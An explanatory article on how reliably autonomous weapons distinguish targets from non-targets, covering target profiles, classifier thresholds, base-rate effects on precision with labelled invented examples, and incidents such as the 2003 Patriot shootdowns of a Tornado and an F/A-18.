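# How reliably autonomous weapons tell targets apart, and how this changes as target categories broaden

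## What does it mean for a weapon to tell targets apart?

An autonomous weapon selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. Armed forces have used such weapons for decades. The Phalanx, a radar-guided gun that the United States Navy developed to defend its ships against airborne threats, entered service in 1980. The legal scholar Aurel Sari notes in *Target Selection by Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) that these weapons have so far mainly attacked missiles and military aircraft, in places with few civilians. Better sensors and machine learning (software that learns patterns from examples) will probably extend their use to more kinds of targets and places.

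Telling targets apart means sorting what a weapon's sensors detect into things to attack and things to leave alone. The people who deploy the weapon choose a target category, the kind of person or object it should attack, and the weapon searches for instances. The choice of category matters a lot because a sensor can register nearly everything that makes an object a radar of a certain model, but very little of what makes a person an enemy fighter.

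Richard Moyes contrasts autonomous weapons with older ways of aiming in *Target profiles* (2019), a discussion paper for Article 36, a British organisation that promotes public scrutiny of weapons. An artillery crew applies force to a "where and when", because a person has judged that the target is at a particular place at a particular time, whereas an autonomous weapon applies force to a "what". It strikes when sensor data match a stored description, without anyone having fixed the exact place or time. On this account, landmines and missile-defence guns belong to the same broad family.

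### Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems

Under the US Department of Defense's definition, a weapon is autonomous if it can choose and attack targets after activation with no more input from an operator. Lundgren and Wood (2026), in *Defining Autonomous Weapon Systems*, call this the standard view and find versions of it among governments, the Red Cross and campaigners against such weapons. A United Nations group of governmental experts adopted similar wording for lethal systems by consensus on 4 September 2026. The wording does not yet bind anyone. In November, the Seventh Review Conference of the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, the treaty under which the group works, agreed to develop an instrument within two years but gave no mandate to negotiate a binding treaty (Anews, *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty*, 2026).

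People still make part of the selection, because they choose the category and the weapon finds the individual target within it. Sari therefore argues that target selection is not a fully automated function even in a genuinely autonomous system. According to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, in den Bosch stated for the record, shortly before the experts adopted their report, that a system still counts as autonomous under the definition if it determines for itself which objects within a category to engage. He contrasted this with an attack on a specific group that the attackers have themselves determined, such as one particular formation.

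By that logic, target lock alone does not make a drone autonomous, because a person still chooses the target. Target lock keeps the drone following the one object its operator has picked, and can complete an attack after jamming has cut the radio link.

A decision-support system is software that finds, ranks or recommends targets for human users but does not itself apply force. One example is the Israeli military's Lavender, which Wood, Robbins and colleagues describe in *Stop Saying "AI"* (2026). It uses data such as phone and messaging records, social media connections and frequent changes of residence to give risk scores to people in a database, and flags those with the highest scores for possible attack. Most public information about it comes from journalists' interviews with Israeli intelligence analysts.

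Autonomous weapons and decision-support systems can both mistake a civilian for a fighter. Blanchard and Bruun (2025) write in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems in Military Targeting* that after such a mistake, an autonomous weapon attacks unless something prevents it, whereas a decision-support system causes harm only if a person accepts the output and acts on it. A single machine can work either way. In manual mode, the American Patriot air-defence system detects and selects a target but leaves the operator to engage it, while in "auto-fire" mode it engages the target independently.

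### One engagement, step by step

Moyes reduces the process to sensor, analysis and force. Military doctrine divides it into find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. The details differ between weapons, but an example shows the usual steps. Suppose a commander sends a flying weapon with an infrared camera to attack tanks along ten kilometres of road.

The camera records how much heat radiation arrives from each direction as a grid of numbers, one per pixel. Detection software searches the grid for patches that stand out from their surroundings, such as a warm shape on cooler ground, and discards the rest. At this stage, the software may discard a tank that has stood under netting all night with its engine off, without ever classifying it.

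Each remaining patch then goes to a classifier, software that assigns a sensor reading or image to one of a set of classes. Automatic target recognition is the use of classifiers to find and label military targets in sensor data. Modern classifiers have usually learned from labelled images, and they output a score for each class, such as 0.86 for "tank", 0.09 for "lorry" and 0.05 for "tractor". The scores look like probabilities, but patches that score 0.86 for "tank" won't necessarily be tanks 86% of the time. In the most common design, the scores also add up to one, with no option for "none of these". The classifier therefore still assigns an unknown object, meaning one of a kind absent from the training data, to one of the classes, sometimes with a high score.

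Next the software compares the score with a threshold that people have set. If the threshold *t* is 0.8, the patch in the example counts as a tank; if *t* is 0.9, it does not. Two rates describe the effect of that choice:

- The detection rate is the share of real targets that the system labels as targets, or P(score ≥ *t*, given a target).
- The false alarm rate is the share of non-targets that the system labels as targets, or P(score ≥ *t*, given a non-target).

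Raising the threshold can lower either rate but never raise it, so a more cautious weapon also tends to miss more tanks. Precision is the share of things labelled as targets that really are targets. Neither rate alone determines it, because it also depends on the base rate, the share of real targets among everything the sensor examines.

Tracking software links the patch in one image to the patch in the next so that the weapon follows the same vehicle while both move. This step can fail even after a correct classification. If a tank and a lorry cross behind a building, the software may attach one vehicle's label to the other. The weapon then attacks if other conditions are met, such as the vehicle being inside the permitted area. Some systems then assess the result. The Phalanx runs from search through threat evaluation and tracking to kill assessment without operator input during the engagement.

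A weapon can get its sensor reading from a shared sensing platform instead of its own camera. Such a platform is a network that merges data from many sensors and gives many units and weapons the same picture, so detection and classification may already have happened outside the weapon.

Performance at every step varies with operating conditions such as viewing angle, background, weather and concealment, so the size of a training set is a poor guide to performance on its own. The Cheongeom, a South Korean anti-tank missile, is advertised as having been trained on more than 800,000 image frames. Wood and colleagues calculate that this would make less than ten hours of film, and ask whether that is enough for a weapon that destroys vehicles and probably kills the people inside. They grant that the developers probably chose the frames with care. It would be more useful to know how many angles,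 seasons and kinds of camouflage the frames cover.

### The target profile

A target profile is the set of sensor conditions that make a weapon apply force. It represents the category of target the commander has in mind in terms of sensor data, which is all the weapon has to work with.

Anti-radar weapons such as the American Shrike and the Israeli Harpy attack the source of a radar signal. When their users want to destroy an air-defence site, as they may, the signal is a good substitute for the site, because such a site normally needs radar to find aircraft, and each model of radar transmits at characteristic frequencies and in characteristic pulses that few other things produce. But the signal disappears if the crew switches the radar off, even though the site is still there, and a decoy transmitter can produce a matching signal where there is no site.

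For a tank, the substitute may be a pattern of heat and shape: a warm engine, a hull of a certain length, and a turret. This pattern fits its target less closely, because a tank with a cold engine may not match it and an excavator with a warm engine may come close.

Moyes pictures the problem as two overlapping sets, the things people mean to attack (*C*) and the things that match the weapon's target profile (*P*). The weapon can attack anything in *P*, so things in *P* but outside *C* are potential wrong strikes. Things in *C* but outside *P* are targets it will miss. If the profile is built from the sound signature of one enemy ship, the sets may almost coincide. A typical anti-personnel mine has the profile "more than 10 kilograms of pressure", which civilians, animals and vehicles also match. Narrowing a profile reduces wrong strikes but tends to increase misses.

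Moyes also considers a weapon that responds to the heat of any vehicle engine. A commander may intend to hit only armoured vehicles, but the weapon will also respond to civilian cars and lorries if they use the same area. Testing it only against armoured vehicles, and then telling commanders that it targets armoured vehicles, would hide the fact they most need to know, which is that civilian vehicles trigger it too. He argues that a commander must understand everything that will trigger the weapon, intended or not.

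Machine learning makes a weapon's target profile harder to state. A mine's profile is easy to describe, but the profile of a classifier trained to recognize tanks consists of every possible image that scores above its threshold, which nobody can list. The false matches may look nothing like a tank to a person.

Some participants in the diplomatic debate have proposed giving weapons a second profile, for things to spare, so that a weapon would shut itself off when it detected an ambulance, for example. Moyes objects that many kinds of vehicle serve as ambulances, and their markings are not always visible. His more fundamental objection is that the law presumes people and objects are civilian unless there is evidence to the contrary, whereas a list of protected signatures puts the burden on civilians to show that they belong on it. If nothing else about the weapon's use changes, a rule that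 only withholds fire can only reduce the number of strikes. But Moyes worries that commanders would come to trust the rule and use the weapon in places where they would otherwise have held back. He is more comfortable with a ship's missile-defence gun that stops firing when an aircraft is about to cross its line of fire, since protected objects can appear there in only a few, recognisable ways.

### A ladder of target categories

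In recent work on definitions, Lundgren and Wood find the standard view too broad for most purposes, since it covers everything from landmines to missile interceptors. They propose a base definition to which users add terms, including whether the weapon is anti-personnel (for use against people) or anti-materiel (for use against objects). An anti-materiel weapon can often identify a type of vehicle, ship or aircraft by its distinctive markers, but it may still kill people, since many of these targets have crews. Lundgren and Wood also judge that machines generally identify such targets more reliably than they assess whether a person is a combatant, but they give no test figures.

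The division is useful but coarse, because the anti-materiel category "vehicle serving the enemy" is still very hard to identify. The table lists eight categories, roughly from best to worst defined.

| Target category | What a sensor can observe | What remains to infer |
|---|---|---|
| A specific radar emitter | Frequency, pulse pattern, direction of the signal | That the source is a real enemy radar and not a decoy |
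| One model of tank | Outline, dimensions, heat pattern | Which side operates it, and whether it is a wreck |
| Any tank | Tracks, turret, gun, heat | The same, and that an unfamiliar model belongs to the class |
| Any military vehicle | Size, shape, paint, sometimes a mounted weapon | That an ordinary lorry or pick-up belongs to an armed force |
| Any vehicle serving the enemy | A vehicle, its position and its route | Its present task, its load and whom it serves |
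| An armed person | A human figure and an object shaped like a weapon | That the object is a weapon |
| A fighter | Clothing, equipment, movements, company | Membership of an armed force or group, and that the person is not wounded or surrendering |
| A civilian taking a direct part in hostilities | Actions during a short period | The purpose of those actions, their link to the fighting and whether they have ended |

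The radar and the tanks are defined largely by how they are built, which changes slowly, and a sensor can measure much of it. "Any military vehicle" is a mixed category, because an armoured personnel carrier looks military and a requisitioned lorry may not. "Any vehicle serving the enemy" is defined by what someone is doing with the vehicle, so it can include one of two identical vans and exclude the other. Whether a person is a fighter or a participating civilian depends on membership, intention and timing, and a better camera may reveal none of these. Moyes similarly argues that because combatants' status can change, it is hard to see which visible markers would reliably track it.

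"An armed person" is hard to place in this order. The category depends more on what a sensor can observe than "a fighter" does, but it corresponds less well to anything an attacker may lawfully strike. Police officers, guards and farmers carry guns, and a fighter may not be carrying one, so a category can be the wrong one to use even when it is fairly easy to recognise.

### Recognition and lawfulness

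Distinction is the rule in the law of war that attackers may direct attacks only at fighters and military objectives. Civilians are protected from attack except while they take a direct part in hostilities, and fighters who are wounded or surrendering are also protected. An object can be a military objective by nature, because it is inherently military, or by use, because of what someone is doing with it. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) lists missiles, tanks, military radars and warships as objectives by nature. ICRC's *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) illustrates the use category with a civilian bus that carried military personnel but returned to purely civilian use before the strike. Those who plan an attack must also do everything feasible to verify that the target is lawful.

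Assessing any strike therefore means asking both whether the system recognised its category correctly and whether the thing it struck was a lawful target. A weapon with the category "bus" that hits the ICRC's bus has made no recognition error, but it has hit a civilian object. Similarly, a weapon with the category "person in enemy uniform" may correctly identify a soldier who is trying to surrender, but that soldier is not a lawful target. Conversely, a weapon looking for tanks may mistake an enemy self-propelled gun for one. The classifier has then made an error, but the gun is still a military objective.

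Whether a weapon recognises objects correctly and whether a strike is lawful are questions that need different evidence. On a test range, engineers know what every object is, so they can count how often the classifier labels it correctly. The lawfulness of a strike depends on facts at the time and place of the attack, such as who is using a bus that afternoon, and the range does not reproduce those facts. A score of 98 out of 100 vehicles labelled correctly measures recognition for those vehicles under those conditions. It also reveals a good deal about lawful targeting if the category was one model of tank, but very little if it was "vehicle serving the enemy".

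## How does the breadth of a category change the share of wrong strikes?

If a weapon attacks everything it labels as a target, the share of its strikes that hit something outside the target category is one minus its precision. Precision depends on the detection rate, the false alarm rate and the base rate. Broadening a category can change all three, so the share of wrong strikes can rise or fall depending on how people broaden the category.

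A "wrong strike" here means a strike on something outside the category, whether or not the strike is unlawful.

### Precision from three rates

Let *d* be the detection rate, *f* the false alarm rate and *b* the base rate. Precision is the probability that a thing is a target, given that the system has labelled it as one. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for reversing a conditional probability, gives:

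P(target | label) = P(label | target) × P(target) / P(label)

The top of the fraction is *d* × *b*. The bottom covers both ways in which the system can apply the label: correctly to a target, with probability *db*, or mistakenly to a non-target, with probability *f*(1 − *b*). So:

precision = *db* / (*db* + *f*(1 − *b*))

*The Probabilistic Foundations of Surveillance Failure* (2025) applies the same formula to people a surveillance system flags, and describes a "base-rate trap". When targets are rare, nearly everyone the system examines is a non-target, so even a small false alarm rate can produce more false alarms than correct detections.

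People are bad at this calculation. *Base rate neglect in computer science education* (2022) discusses a well-known puzzle in which a medical test catches every case of a disease but also gives a positive result for 5% of healthy people. If one person in 1,000 has the disease, a positive result is right only about 2% of the time. This is easier to see by counting cases, since about 50 healthy people test positive for every sick one.

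### Three invented cases

The table does the same for three target categories. All the rates and numbers of objects are invented.

| | Radar emitters | Tanks | Fighters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targets | 20 | 20 | 50 |
| Everything examined | 1,000 objects | 1,000 vehicles | 10,000 people |
| Detection rate | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.8 |
| False alarm rate | 0.0001 | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Targets struck | 19 | 19 | 40 |
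| Wrong strikes | 0.098 | 9.8 | 497.5 |
| Precision | 99.5% | 66% | 7% |

The strike counts are averages, so 0.098 means about one wrong strike in ten such searches. The radar and tank cases differ only in the false alarm rate. A rate of 1% makes about one strike in three wrong. In the fighter case, the weapon hits about 12 non-fighters for each fighter.

The fighter case combines a weaker classifier with rarer targets, and either alone would reduce precision well below the tank case's 66%. If the fighter classifier had the tank classifier's error rates, its precision would be 32%. If it kept its own error rates but fighters were as common as tanks, precision would be 25%. To match the tank case's precision while still detecting 80% of the fighters, the fighter classifier would need a false alarm rate of about 0.2%, roughly 1/24 of the rate in the table.

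The rarer the targets are, therefore, the lower the false alarm rate must be. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, complains that researchers who build software to detect computer intrusions still don't clearly understand what counts as low, two decades after a well-known paper warned them about base rates.

Published error rates are also easy to misread because similar names refer to different quantities. In the numerical examples in Wolf's *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (2025), the "rate of false positives" is the share of flagged people who are civilians (one minus precision). *Aided and Automatic Target Recognition* (Ratches, Walters and colleagues, 1997) measures false alarms per unit of area in the sensor's view. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* cites a disputed press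 report that Lavender had a "misidentification rate" of 10%. This could mean that one flagged person in ten was not a militant, which is a precision of 90%. It could also mean that the system flagged 10% of all the civilians it examined, which in a population of 2.3 million would be more than 200,000 people.

### What a stricter threshold buys and costs

Because a stricter threshold tends to lower detections as well as false alarms, engineers plot the two rates against each other in a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, on which each point is one possible threshold. Kish, Jacques and Pachter (2005), in *Optimal Control of Sensor Threshold for Autonomous Wide Area Search Munitions*, use a simple curve:

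*f* = *d* / (*c* − (*c* − 1)*d*)

Here *c* is larger for better classifiers. The invented tank classifier fits this curve when *c* is about 1,880. If its users raise the threshold until it detects 80% of tanks, the false alarm rate falls to about 0.2%. The weapon then hits 16 tanks instead of 19, but wrong strikes fall from 9.8 to about 2, and precision rises from 66% to 88%.

For the fighter classifier, *c* is only 76. Halving its detection rate to 40% leaves 20 fighters hit and about 87 wrong strikes, a precision of 19%. No threshold gives a precision above about 28% at this base rate, because on this curve the ratio of *d* to *f* can approach *c* but never exceed it. Real classifiers won't follow the curve exactly, but any classifier has a ceiling on its precision if some non-targets score as high as the most obvious targets.

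Kish and colleagues calculate the trade-off between hitting the target and hitting look-alikes for a flying weapon that destroys itself in its first attack. In one scenario, it searches for a single target among an average of 25 look-alikes. The attack threshold that maximizes its chance of hitting the target gives it a 53.5% chance of doing so and a 31.8% chance of hitting a look-alike. A looser threshold would make it less likely to hit the target, because it would more often attack a look-alike first. If planners cap the chance of hitting a look-alike at 20%, the chance of hitting the target falls only to 48.3%.

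In another scenario, the target's approximate position is known, but the weapon must search far beyond it, over an area with nearly 400 look-alikes. Under the same cap, the chance of hitting the target falls from 61.5% to 5.7%. Kish and colleagues get much better results by letting the threshold change during the flight, which in effect switches the sensor off once the weapon has moved too far from the target's likely position. Most of the gain comes from searching a smaller area.

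### Area and time

Jacques (2002), in *Modeling Considerations for Wide Area Search Munition Effectiveness Analysis*, calculates the rate of false attacks per square kilometre, α, by multiplying the density of look-alikes by the chance that the weapon attacks a given one. A search of area *A* produces α*A* false attack decisions on average, and if the look-alikes are scattered at random, the chance of at least one is 1 − e^(−α*A*). At a rate of one false attack decision per 100 square kilometres, that chance is 39% for a search of 50 square kilometres and 86% for 200.

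Commanders usually start where they expect targets to be, so a wider search mostly adds non-targets and lowers precision. Suppose the weapon in the tank example also searches a stretch of road with another 1,000 civilian vehicles and no tanks. Wrong strikes rise to 19.8, and precision falls from 66% to 49%. Precision would stay the same if the ratio of targets to look-alikes were the same everywhere, because correct and wrong strikes would grow in proportion.

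A longer search has a similar effect when traffic keeps bringing new vehicles into view. A weapon that circles over a road may also score the same vehicle repeatedly and attack the first time the score passes the threshold. If each look had an independent 1% risk of a false alarm, the risk of at least one in ten looks would be nearly 10%. The real increase is probably smaller, because a vehicle that looks harmless in one image tends to look harmless in the next.

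### Merging similar kinds

Merging kinds of object that look alike, such as two models of tank, broadens a category and often makes recognition more accurate. The following confusion matrix, again with invented numbers, shows how a classifier labels 100 T-72 tanks, 100 T-80 tanks and 800 civilian lorries.

| True kind | Labelled T-72 | Labelled T-80 | Labelled lorry |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-72 | 75 | 20 | 5 |
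| T-80 | 18 | 77 | 5 |
| Lorry | 4 | 4 | 792 |

With three classes, the classifier gets 944 of the 1,000 vehicles right, or 94.4%. If "T-72" and "T-80" become the single class "tank", the 38 confusions between them no longer count as errors, and accuracy rises to 98.2%. *Combining SAR Simulators to Train ATR Models with Synthetic Data* (2025) reports a similar effect in a real classifier of radar images, which labelled 20.4% of T-72 images as T-62s. Merging the two classes raised its overall accuracy from about 88% to 92%.

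Recognising a broader category also takes less visual detail. Ratches and colleagues describe work by John Johnson in the 1950s, which found that human observers could recognise a kind of object when they could make out four pairs of lines across its smaller dimension, but needed eight pairs to identify the exact model. If something similar holds for machines, a weapon that only has to classify a vehicle as a tank can do so from further away, or with a worse camera, than one that has to identify the model.

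Even when merging categories, developers can train the classifier to separate the models and then add up the scores, as *Harnessing Superclasses for Learning from Hierarchical Databases* (2024) does with everyday images. Accuracy in that paper approached 100% as the classes became few and very different. *Understanding the Impact of Label Granularity on CNN-based Image Classification* (2019) finds that training on finer labels sometimes improves results even when only the coarse label matters.

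The gain from merging categories depends on how similar they look. In *Comparing fine-grained and coarse-grained object detection for ecology* (2024), merging helped most with three similar species of kangaroo and less with animals that look different. Merging also doesn't remove confusions with things outside the merged class. The network in *Towards SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2024) labelled some T-72 tanks as bulldozers, possibly because both look rectangular in radar images, and it would still do so if every tank model shared one label. The opposite error, labelling a bulldozer as a tank, is the one that endangers civilians, but the network did not make it in its test.

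In the invented matrix, the merger doesn't lower the share of strikes that hit lorries either. A weapon that attacks only what it labels "T-72" hits four lorries in 97 strikes, and one that attacks anything it labels as either tank hits eight in 198, which is about 4% in both cases. The share of wrong strikes falls from 23% to 4% only because hits on T-80s now count as correct. In Jacques's model, too, an attack on one valid type of target doesn't count as false if the weapon mistook it for another, but each added type brings false attacks of its own.

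A merged category can also be too broad. *Comparative Study of Out-of-the-Box Technology for Automatic Target Detection and Recognition* (2026) puts tanks, military trucks, cars and buses into a single "vehicle" class. This is a sensible way to test whether software can find vehicles, but even a perfect score would not show whether it can tell military vehicles from civilian ones.

### Defining a category by function, allegiance or conduct

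"Vehicle serving the enemy" and "fighter" are broad in a different sense, because appearance is at best a clue to whether something or someone belongs in the category. Wolf calls such clues proxy features, in contrast to the features that make someone a lawful target. A uniform is a good proxy for membership of an army where soldiers have to wear it and nobody else wears it. Weaker proxies make reliability fall for four reasons.

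Members of a broader category vary more. Vehicles serving the enemy might include fuel tankers, motorcycles and buses, and no single pattern fits them all. Wolf gives a hypothetical example in which 99% of the people who fully match a profile are targets, but only half of all targets fully match it. To find more of the other half, users must accept partial matches, which include more civilians. This variety also makes it more likely that the training data lacks some kinds of member. In Shaya's *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?* (2026), a classifier trained without images of a few vehicle types from a certain angle, but with such images of the rest, mostly assigned those few to the other types.

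Members of a broader category also resemble civilian objects more closely. Jacques notes that a weapon looking for a Scud missile launcher in a desert will make far fewer false attacks than one looking for a command van near a motorway junction, because the van has many more look-alikes and each is harder to rule out. The number of false attacks depends on the mix of look-alikes as well as how many there are. In one of Jacques's examples, a weapon mistakes three kinds of non-target for targets 5%, 10% and 20% of the time. These kinds make up 60%, 10% and 30% of the non-target objects, so the average false alarm rate is 10%. If the first and last shares were swapped, the same weapon would have a rate of 14.5%.

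In the extreme case, the sensor cannot detect any difference between targets and non-targets. If 3 of 100 identical white vans carry ammunition for the enemy, the classifier will flag the same proportion of vans with and without ammunition, so *d* equals *f* and the formula reduces to precision = *b*. Only 3% of strikes will be correct, whatever the threshold. A sensor that observed people loading the ammunition could be much more accurate, and combining several weak clues can also help. But fighters who know what the weapon looks for have a strong reason to hide it.

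The third problem is that targets are rare among look-alikes. A functional category may well have more members than "tank", but the weapon must also consider far more candidates, such as every vehicle on the road or every adult in a town. An American programme to find al-Qaeda couriers had this problem. According to the 2012 slides in The Intercept's *SKYNET* (2015), the National Security Agency searched the records of about 55 million mobile phones in Pakistan for travel and calling patterns like those of couriers. At a setting that missed half of the known couriers, the false alarm rate was 0.18%, which Popular Science's *Can The NSA's Machines Recognize A Terrorist?* calculates would mean about 99,000 false alarms. With more training data, the agency cut the rate to 0.008%, which would still mean about 4,400. If 100 of the phones had belonged to couriers, an invented figure, the improved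 system would have found 50 of them, and its precision would have been about 1%. The slides describe a search for people to monitor and mention no strikes.

How rare targets are depends on the place as well as the category. If the fighter classifier from the table examined people in a trench line where nine in ten were fighters, its precision would be above 99%. A broad category can work where there are almost no civilians, but that doesn't mean it will work in a town.

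Finally, developers lack agreed labels to train on. People will nearly always agree that a clear photograph of a tank shows a tank, but whether a certain man is a fighter is an intelligence judgement that may be disputed or out of date. The courier programme had only seven known couriers, far too few to measure a detection rate well. The analysts found more by searching intelligence reports for the word "courier", and assumed that randomly chosen phone users were not couriers. Fortune (2024) relays claims by Israeli intelligence sources that Lavender's training data on militants included some civil defence workers. Labels can also go out of date, and Colijn and Podar (2025) point out in *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* that a change in uniforms or legal definitions can make a trained classifier obsolete.

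Wrong labels also distort the error rates. If civil defence workers are labelled as militants in the data, any test that uses those labels will count flagging them as a correct detection. The measured false alarm rate will then be too low, and any precision calculated from it too high.

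## How have weapons limited to narrow categories performed in use?

A weapon with a narrow target category should make few wrong strikes if few other things match its profile and few of those come into view. But public accounts of such weapons mostly describe single incidents, which can't be used to calculate error rates. The fullest record is of the American Patriot air-defence system, which shot down two allied aircraft in 2003 when its only intended targets were missiles.

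### Missiles approaching a ship

The Phalanx gun's radar looks for objects flying fast towards the ship. Very little civilian traffic moves that way over open water, so the target profile can be simple. *Increasing complexity* (Kayser and Pletsch, 2023), a report for the Dutch peace organisation PAX, gives three reasons why guns like Phalanx and the similar Goalkeeper have caused far less concern than newer weapons: they cover a restricted area, the user is on the spot and can switch them off, and the user can easily understand what will trigger them. Only the last reason concerns recognition, since the first two depend on where navies put the guns and who stays beside them.

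Phalanx has seldom had to fire in combat. On 30 January 2024, the destroyer USS Gravely shot down an anti-ship cruise missile that the Houthi movement in Yemen had launched towards the Red Sea, according to a US Central Command statement in EurAsian Times' *US Navy’s 4,000 Rounds-A-Minute Phalanx Gun Shoots Down Houthi Missile*. The ship reportedly used its Phalanx, which no American warship had needed to do earlier in the Houthi campaign, as Altman notes in *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*.

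During the 1991 Gulf War, the crew of HMS Exeter saw smoke from an oil well that Iraqi troops had blown up and wrongly warned nearby ships of a likely missile. The battleship USS Missouri released chaff, a cloud of radar-reflecting material that decoys missiles. The Phalanx on USS Jarrett, already set to engage automatically, locked on to the chaff and fired, and some of its rounds hit Missouri. The US Navy called the damage superficial, according to The War Zone's *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video*.

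In June 1996, the Japanese destroyer Yuugiri shot down an American A-6 Intruder that was towing a practice target. The target had a radar-reflecting surface to make it easier to lock on to, but the crew targeted the aircraft instead, according to The War Zone's *The Last Time a Japanese Warship Shot Down a U.S. Navy Plane*. Both aviators ejected safely. A Japanese investigation blamed the gunnery officer and the captain, according to The Virginian-Pilot's *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese* (1996). The failure was more one of human aim than of classification, although nothing in the gun's own processing stopped it from firing at a towing aircraft.

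Calculating an error rate from such incidents would require a count of the aircraft, birds and decoys that these guns tracked but did not fire on.

### Radar emitters

Harpy can circle over an area for up to nine hours, searching for radar signals. According to CEPA, an American policy institute, it attacks only emitters within an area and frequency range that a human operator chose beforehand. These two settings are the main safeguard against attacks on civilian radars, such as those of airports and merchant ships. CEPA calls the weapon's behaviour predictable but notes that it could still cause collateral damage. For example, Harpy cannot tell from a radar signal who is near the antenna.

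Harpy can behave predictably and still choose the wrong target, because it will attack a friendly or civilian radar that transmits in the chosen frequency range inside the chosen area. CEPA gives no figures for how often this or any other error has happened.

The evidence for a newer version, the Mini Harpy, is weaker still. This version adds a camera to the radar sensor, and a person watching the video approves each attack. The only evidence that it also has a "fully autonomous" mode is the developer's advertising, as reported by Kayser and Pletsch, who say it is unclear what the mode would involve.

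### Armoured vehicles and ships

Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile, carries a short-wavelength radar and compares the reflections with stored signatures of armoured vehicles. Sensor-fuzed munitions look for vehicles from directly above, after a shell or bomb releases them. Each one scans the ground as it falls, usually for heat and often with radar too, and fires a metal slug at a patch that matches a vehicle. Each munition can search only a small area for a short time, so its users need to know roughly where the tanks are before firing.

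Civilian vehicles are a bigger problem for these weapons than for Phalanx, because lorries and tractors, like the intended targets, are warm metal objects on the ground. The target signature excludes some civilian vehicles. Protecting the others depends on users, who can limit the search to an area where they expect only military vehicles.

Lockheed Martin's Long Range Anti-Ship Missile (LRASM), made for the American armed forces, searches for a given type of ship. Wood and colleagues describe it as able to pick out specific targets in a group of vessels. A warship's hull and radar signals are distinctive, and there is little else on the open sea to confuse with them. In a busy strait, however, the missile would have to reject many more ships and would depend more on its classifier.

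Wood and colleagues cite Harpy, Brimstone and LRASM to show that autonomous target selection is not new, but give no error rates for them. Long service shows that armed forces find a weapon acceptable, which is only indirect evidence of how well it recognises targets. Even a record of successful hits would need to separate targets the weapon selected from those a person selected. Later versions of Brimstone can follow a laser spot that a person holds on the target, and a hit made this way is evidence of the person's judgement and the missile's steering, not of the missile's ability to recognise a tank.

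The same problem affects the Cheongeom, the South Korean anti-tank missile trained on more than 800,000 image frames. According to the description Wood and colleagues quote, its software can lock on to fixed targets in an emergency without the operator.

Wood and colleagues doubt that 800,000 frames are enough, but that depends on how varied the frames are. If they are separate photographs, they could show 800,000 different scenes, which would be a large training set. If they come from ten-second clips at 24 frames a second, there are only about 3,300 clips, and most frames are nearly identical to their neighbours. It also matters how many frames show buses, tractors and other things the missile should not attack. Neither the variety nor the number of such frames can be worked out from the advertised total, and knowing both would still not give an error rate.

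### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq, the job of Patriot batteries was to stop ballistic missiles. They had no assigned role against aircraft, but they could defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on radars. This account comes from the Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense. Its full report is classified, and only a summary is public.

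In the early hours of 23 March, local time, a Patriot missile hit a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait after a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. The aircraft had just begun to descend and was at about 18,000 feet. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the Royal Air Force's inquiry.

Patriot had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile. Its software identified such missiles by their flight profile and other characteristics, including the lack of a reply to an "identification friend or foe" (IFF) signal, a radio challenge that friendly aircraft answer automatically. The inquiry called the criteria "very broad" because they covered the many anti-radiation missiles available worldwide, and the Tornado met them as it descended towards its base. The inquiry concluded that the criteria should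 have been much tighter and based on the known threat from Iraq.

In Moyes's terms, the narrow target category had a wide target profile. One criterion was the absence of a signal, so a broken transponder made a friendly aircraft look more like an enemy missile. The Tornado's encrypted IFF had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit instruments did not show. The inquiry found that an encrypted reply would have prevented both the classification and the attack. All coalition aircraft also used an unencrypted mode, but the battery had not loaded the codes for it.

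The Patriot crew saw an icon for an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The control station displays the computers' conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. Such an icon does not show how narrowly the object met the criteria. The crew sent an IFF challenge, got no answer, and had about a minute to decide. Part of their communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so they could reach their battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery and lacked the wider picture of the airspace. They had been trained to react quickly and trust the system. If they had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

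The inquiry named eight contributory factors:

- the classification criteria
- the rules of engagement for anti-radiation missiles
- firing doctrine and crew training
- the battery's operation on its own
- its IFF procedures
- the fault in the Tornado's IFF
- aircraft routing and airspace control
- misleading instructions to aircrew about flying without IFF

US Central Command put more weight on the transponder. Its investigators found no negligence and concluded that the crew had fired in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, according to DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004). The British inquiry agreed that the crew had followed the rules, but it criticized the rules themselves.

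Two days later, a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired a missile at the battery, believing it was the enemy's. Nobody was hurt. A human made this mistake, but it also shows a limit of anti-radar weapons, which can correctly detect a radar without establishing whose it is.

**The F/A-18.** In early April, Patriot shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. John Hawley, a psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that this time the system reported a ballistic missile. After the loss of the Tornado, he explains, batteries had begun keeping their launchers on standby, apparently because commanders wanted a second look before the system could fire. When the missile track appeared, a battalion-level officer ordered the launchers to be ready. The officer meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the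 first available launcher fired.

The track was false, and investigators later attributed it to electromagnetic interference. Ding (2024) explains in *Machine Failing* that when Patriot radars close to each other follow the same aircraft, their pulses can produce "ghost tracks" that resemble the paths of ballistic missiles. Central Command found that operators at two batteries and a command centre had mistaken the jet for an Iraqi missile, according to The Washington Post's *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (2004).

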